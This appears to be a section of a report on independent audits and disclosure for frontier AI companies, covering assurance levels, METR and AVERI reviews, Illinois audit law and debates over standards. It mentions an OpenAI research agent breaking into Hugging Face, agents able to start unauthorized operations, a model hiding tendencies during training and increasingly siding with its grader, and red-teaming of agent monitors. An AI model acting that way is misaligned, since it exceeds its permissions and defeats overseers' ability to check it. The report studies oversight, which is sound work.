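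An auditor can examine evidence that a company has good reason not to publish. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such audits. With 47 co-authors, he proposed four levels of assurance, so that readers would know how much an audit could have missed:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
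|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, using the model through an ordinary software connection and reading some private documents | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months, with deeper access to key systems, internal records and staff | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
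| 3. High | Several years, with full access to every model and the right to examine anything | Deception that compromises the auditor's own monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend the first level for leading AI systems in general and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced companies. When they wrote in January 2026, nobody could yet carry out the third or fourth level.

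They also want auditors to examine whole companies, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead readers about its developer. A company might show auditors a well-protected public chatbot while running a more dangerous model internally. Six months later, OpenAI's research model broke into Hugging Face. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products could have been entirely accurate and still missed it.

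Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, thinks auditors should also examine models during training, because a model might show a worrying tendency partway through and then learn to hide it before the final test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes Apollo's study of an OpenAI model at different stages of training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with the grader against its developer's preferences 40% of the time and a late version did so 87% of the time, a change that testing only one version would have missed.

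### Outside reviews in 2026

METR did most of the published reviews that used internal evidence. It examined Anthropic's sabotage report (METR (2026)) and Anthropic's claims about automated research (METR (2026)). It also ran a pilot with four companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face and published the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). AVERI tested a Google model.

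| Review | Evidence seen | What the reviewers published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report (March) | The unredacted report and other private material | They agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though several supporting claims were weak |
| Anthropic on automated research (May) | Survey questions, an internal review and some monitoring results | They agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate |
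| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (pilot) | The best internal models, their raw reasoning, and information on how companies used and monitored them | Agents could plausibly start small unauthorized operations but not make them highly robust |
| OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack (August) | Six days on OpenAI's premises | An account of the agents' behavior, but not of how it arose in training |
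| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (August) | The model's answers to secret test questions | The method, but no score |

METR also lists its October and November reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood. They found new weaknesses both times.

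METR's review of Anthropic's claims about automated research is the best evidence that such reviews can inform readers. Anthropic contacted five employees and counted one as a "no" who had never directly answered the key question. METR learned this from private correspondence, so an outsider could not have found the error. Anthropic's document alone would probably not have convinced METR, which accepted the conclusion partly because of its own tests and months of public use without reports that the model had automated a key field.

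Anthropic could have vetoed that review but didn't. It had also let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. In the four-company pilot, by contrast, any company could leave without the public finding out, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company began and withdrew.

To test a private model, an evaluator usually has to show the company the test questions, and the company could then train future models on them. To avoid this, Google and AVERI ran a test in a sealed computing environment. Both sides approved the code before the model and the encrypted questions entered it, and only AVERI could unlock and grade the answers. The safeguards added less than 5% to the computing cost, but negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code took much more effort.

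AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped confirm that the environment was secure. Because AVERI reported the results to Google confidentially, the public learned that this kind of test is possible but learned nothing about how safe Gemini is.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

MINT Research reports that AVERI took no payment for the Gemini test. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models. METR also worked unpaid at OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Both organizations raise money elsewhere. METR announced commitments of about $71 million in August, and AVERI started with $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

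Refusing payment doesn't make an auditor fully independent, because the company still controls access. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships affected the pilot. It challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason to, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

If companies can choose their auditors, they can look for a lenient one. Suppose any auditor would approve 90% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones. If someone else assigns the auditor, a reader who started from even odds should think an approved company is 82% likely to be careful. If a company can quietly try three auditors who judge independently, and publish any approval it gets, 49% of careless companies will get one, and the probability falls to 67%. Brundage has suggested that companies could pay for audits without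 choosing who does them, or that the industry could pool the money.

Illinois has passed the first US state law requiring these audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must receive all necessary materials, according to DLA Piper (2026). Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

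The company still hires the auditor, who checks whether it followed its own safety framework. A company that promised only to test "as appropriate" could pass easily. A high-level summary might also leave out the kind of detail that made METR's review useful. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York's legislature passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

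### How the designs compare

The table applies the five tests of an informative disclosure to each design, assuming the company does no more than the design requires.

| Design | Hard to copy without doing the work? | Could anyone find it false? | Costly if false? | Fixed before the results? | Does it predict conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and test plans set in advance | No | Yes, if exact | Partly | Yes | Mixed record |
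| Common template | No | Partly | No | Partly | Untested |
| Publication by launch | No | Yes, for the date | Partly | No | Untested |
| Change log with reasons | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Untested |
| Logged redactions | No | Partly | Partly | No | Untested |
| Audit with internal access | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Untested |
| Legally protected staff reports | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Untested |
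| Mandatory incident reports | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Untested |

Audits and protected staff reports are the hardest to use for show, because people outside management can contradict the company's account. Staff reports come only when somebody decides to speak, whereas an auditor can look for problems systematically. Less demanding designs, such as dated plans and exact thresholds, are still worth having because an auditor needs them to check against. Thresholds have a mixed record, because Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards it had promised but later dropped its pledge to pause.

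### Are there standards to audit against?

In September 2026, Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the enthusiasm for audits was premature. Cotra, a METR researcher who took part in the OpenAI investigation, was writing in a personal capacity and only about the risk of humans losing control of AI. There is no settled method for measuring that risk, and she finds companies' claims about it too imprecise to prove or disprove, so an auditor who certified such a claim would be giving their own opinion.

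Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would have to trust that investigators weren't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant and spot an incompetent or overly friendly evaluator. Competitors could copy safety methods that work. They rarely learn about these in private, because sharing such details with a rival is legally and socially difficult. Outside scientists, who gain less than company staff from moving fast, could help write the eventual standards.

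She concedes that this can't be complete. Her own team described its methods at OpenAI but didn't publish its code or the prompts it used to analyze the evidence.

Brundage and colleagues made the fullest case on the other side eight months earlier. They argue that publication alone can't create well-founded trust, because many of the important details are legitimately secret and need expert interpretation. Apollo's proposal raises a similar difficulty, since a company that says no version of its model schemed during training may be unable to prove it without publishing valuable training data.

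But Brundage and colleagues accept part of Cotra's premise. They write that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for these audits. Illinois has nevertheless told auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the auditors will have to work out what that means by 2028.

The two positions conflict less if auditors separate facts from verdicts. METR didn't need an agreed standard to discover that an employee hadn't answered a question, but it did need judgment to call the risk very low. Cotra is right that readers should see the reasons for such a judgment. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a LessWrong post that grew partly out of discussions with her, suggests that finding facts and analyzing evidence may take different skills. One group could then gather evidence inside a company while others argue about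 what it means.

Publishing more evidence wouldn't stop a company from choosing what to release. It could publish thousands of pages about tests that went well, and few readers would have time to notice what was missing. Cotra's proposal works best when an outsider decides which questions to investigate.

### Writing for a particular reader

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, say that a company should begin by asking who will use a report and for what decision. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops guidance on responsible AI, and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it.

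Allison-Hope and Wallace don't expect one report to serve both investors and safety researchers. They want companies to report whatever could reasonably change the intended reader's decision, in the same form and on a regular schedule. They cite Anthropic's threat reports, which describe real misuse so that governments, security teams and other developers can recognize it.

The Partnership published draft recommendations in 2026 on what companies should tell investors and others about AI in their financial and sustainability reports. It was still inviting comments in late September, so there is no evidence yet of how well the recommendations work.

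Naming a disclosure's intended reader and the decision it should inform makes it easier to test, because researchers can check whether it helps such readers decide better. The disclosure is no harder to fake, though, because the company still judges what is important enough to include and may prefer an undemanding audience. In sustainability reporting, companies that supported a well-known climate disclosure standard made vaguer commitments than others, so the Partnership's approach also needs outside checks.

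### The costs of disclosure

Some details are dangerous to publish, such as a full account of an unrepaired software flaw or the questions used to test models on biological weapons. Sharing trade secrets with auditors also creates a risk, because thieves can then target the auditor. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either.

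The burden on small developers depends on the design. A dated change log costs almost nothing. The lowest estimate for an audit is $300,000, which is 0.06% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 10% for a startup that earns $3 million. This is a good reason to exempt small developers from audits, but not from correcting their mistakes publicly.

Liability can make companies less candid. Suppose admitting a problem carries a 20% chance of a $50 million lawsuit, for an expected cost of $10 million. If hiding it carries a 10% chance of exposure and a $60 million penalty, the expected cost is only $6 million, so hiding it is cheaper. Raising the penalty for concealment to $150 million would raise that expected cost to $15 million and make admitting the problem cheaper. Lawmakers could also encourage disclosure by limiting damages for problems that companies report promptly.

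Checklists can also displace judgment, because an auditor who only confirms that each required document exists may overlook a danger that isn't on the list. Brundage and colleagues want standard procedures so that readers can compare audits, but they would also let auditors choose their own methods and widen an investigation when something looks wrong.

### When a confidential report is better

A confidential report to a regulator works better than a public one when the regulator can act on the details and publishing them would increase the danger. The clearest case is a flaw that hasn't been fixed. A new dangerous ability may be another, because in Ding's model a confidential channel makes rivals less likely to speed up after a warning. Companies may also report near misses more frankly to a regulator that uses the reports to prevent accidents than to the public, which includes competitors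 and people who might sue.

Publication is better when customers have to choose between companies, when outside scientists could correct a weak argument, or when the regulator lacks the skill or will to act.

A regulator can often receive the full evidence while the public gets a dated notice that gives the subject, the recipient and the reason for secrecy. Readers would know that a report exists and could ask what the regulator did about it. If the reason is an unfixed flaw, the company could commit to publishing the details within a set time after the fix, such as 90 days.
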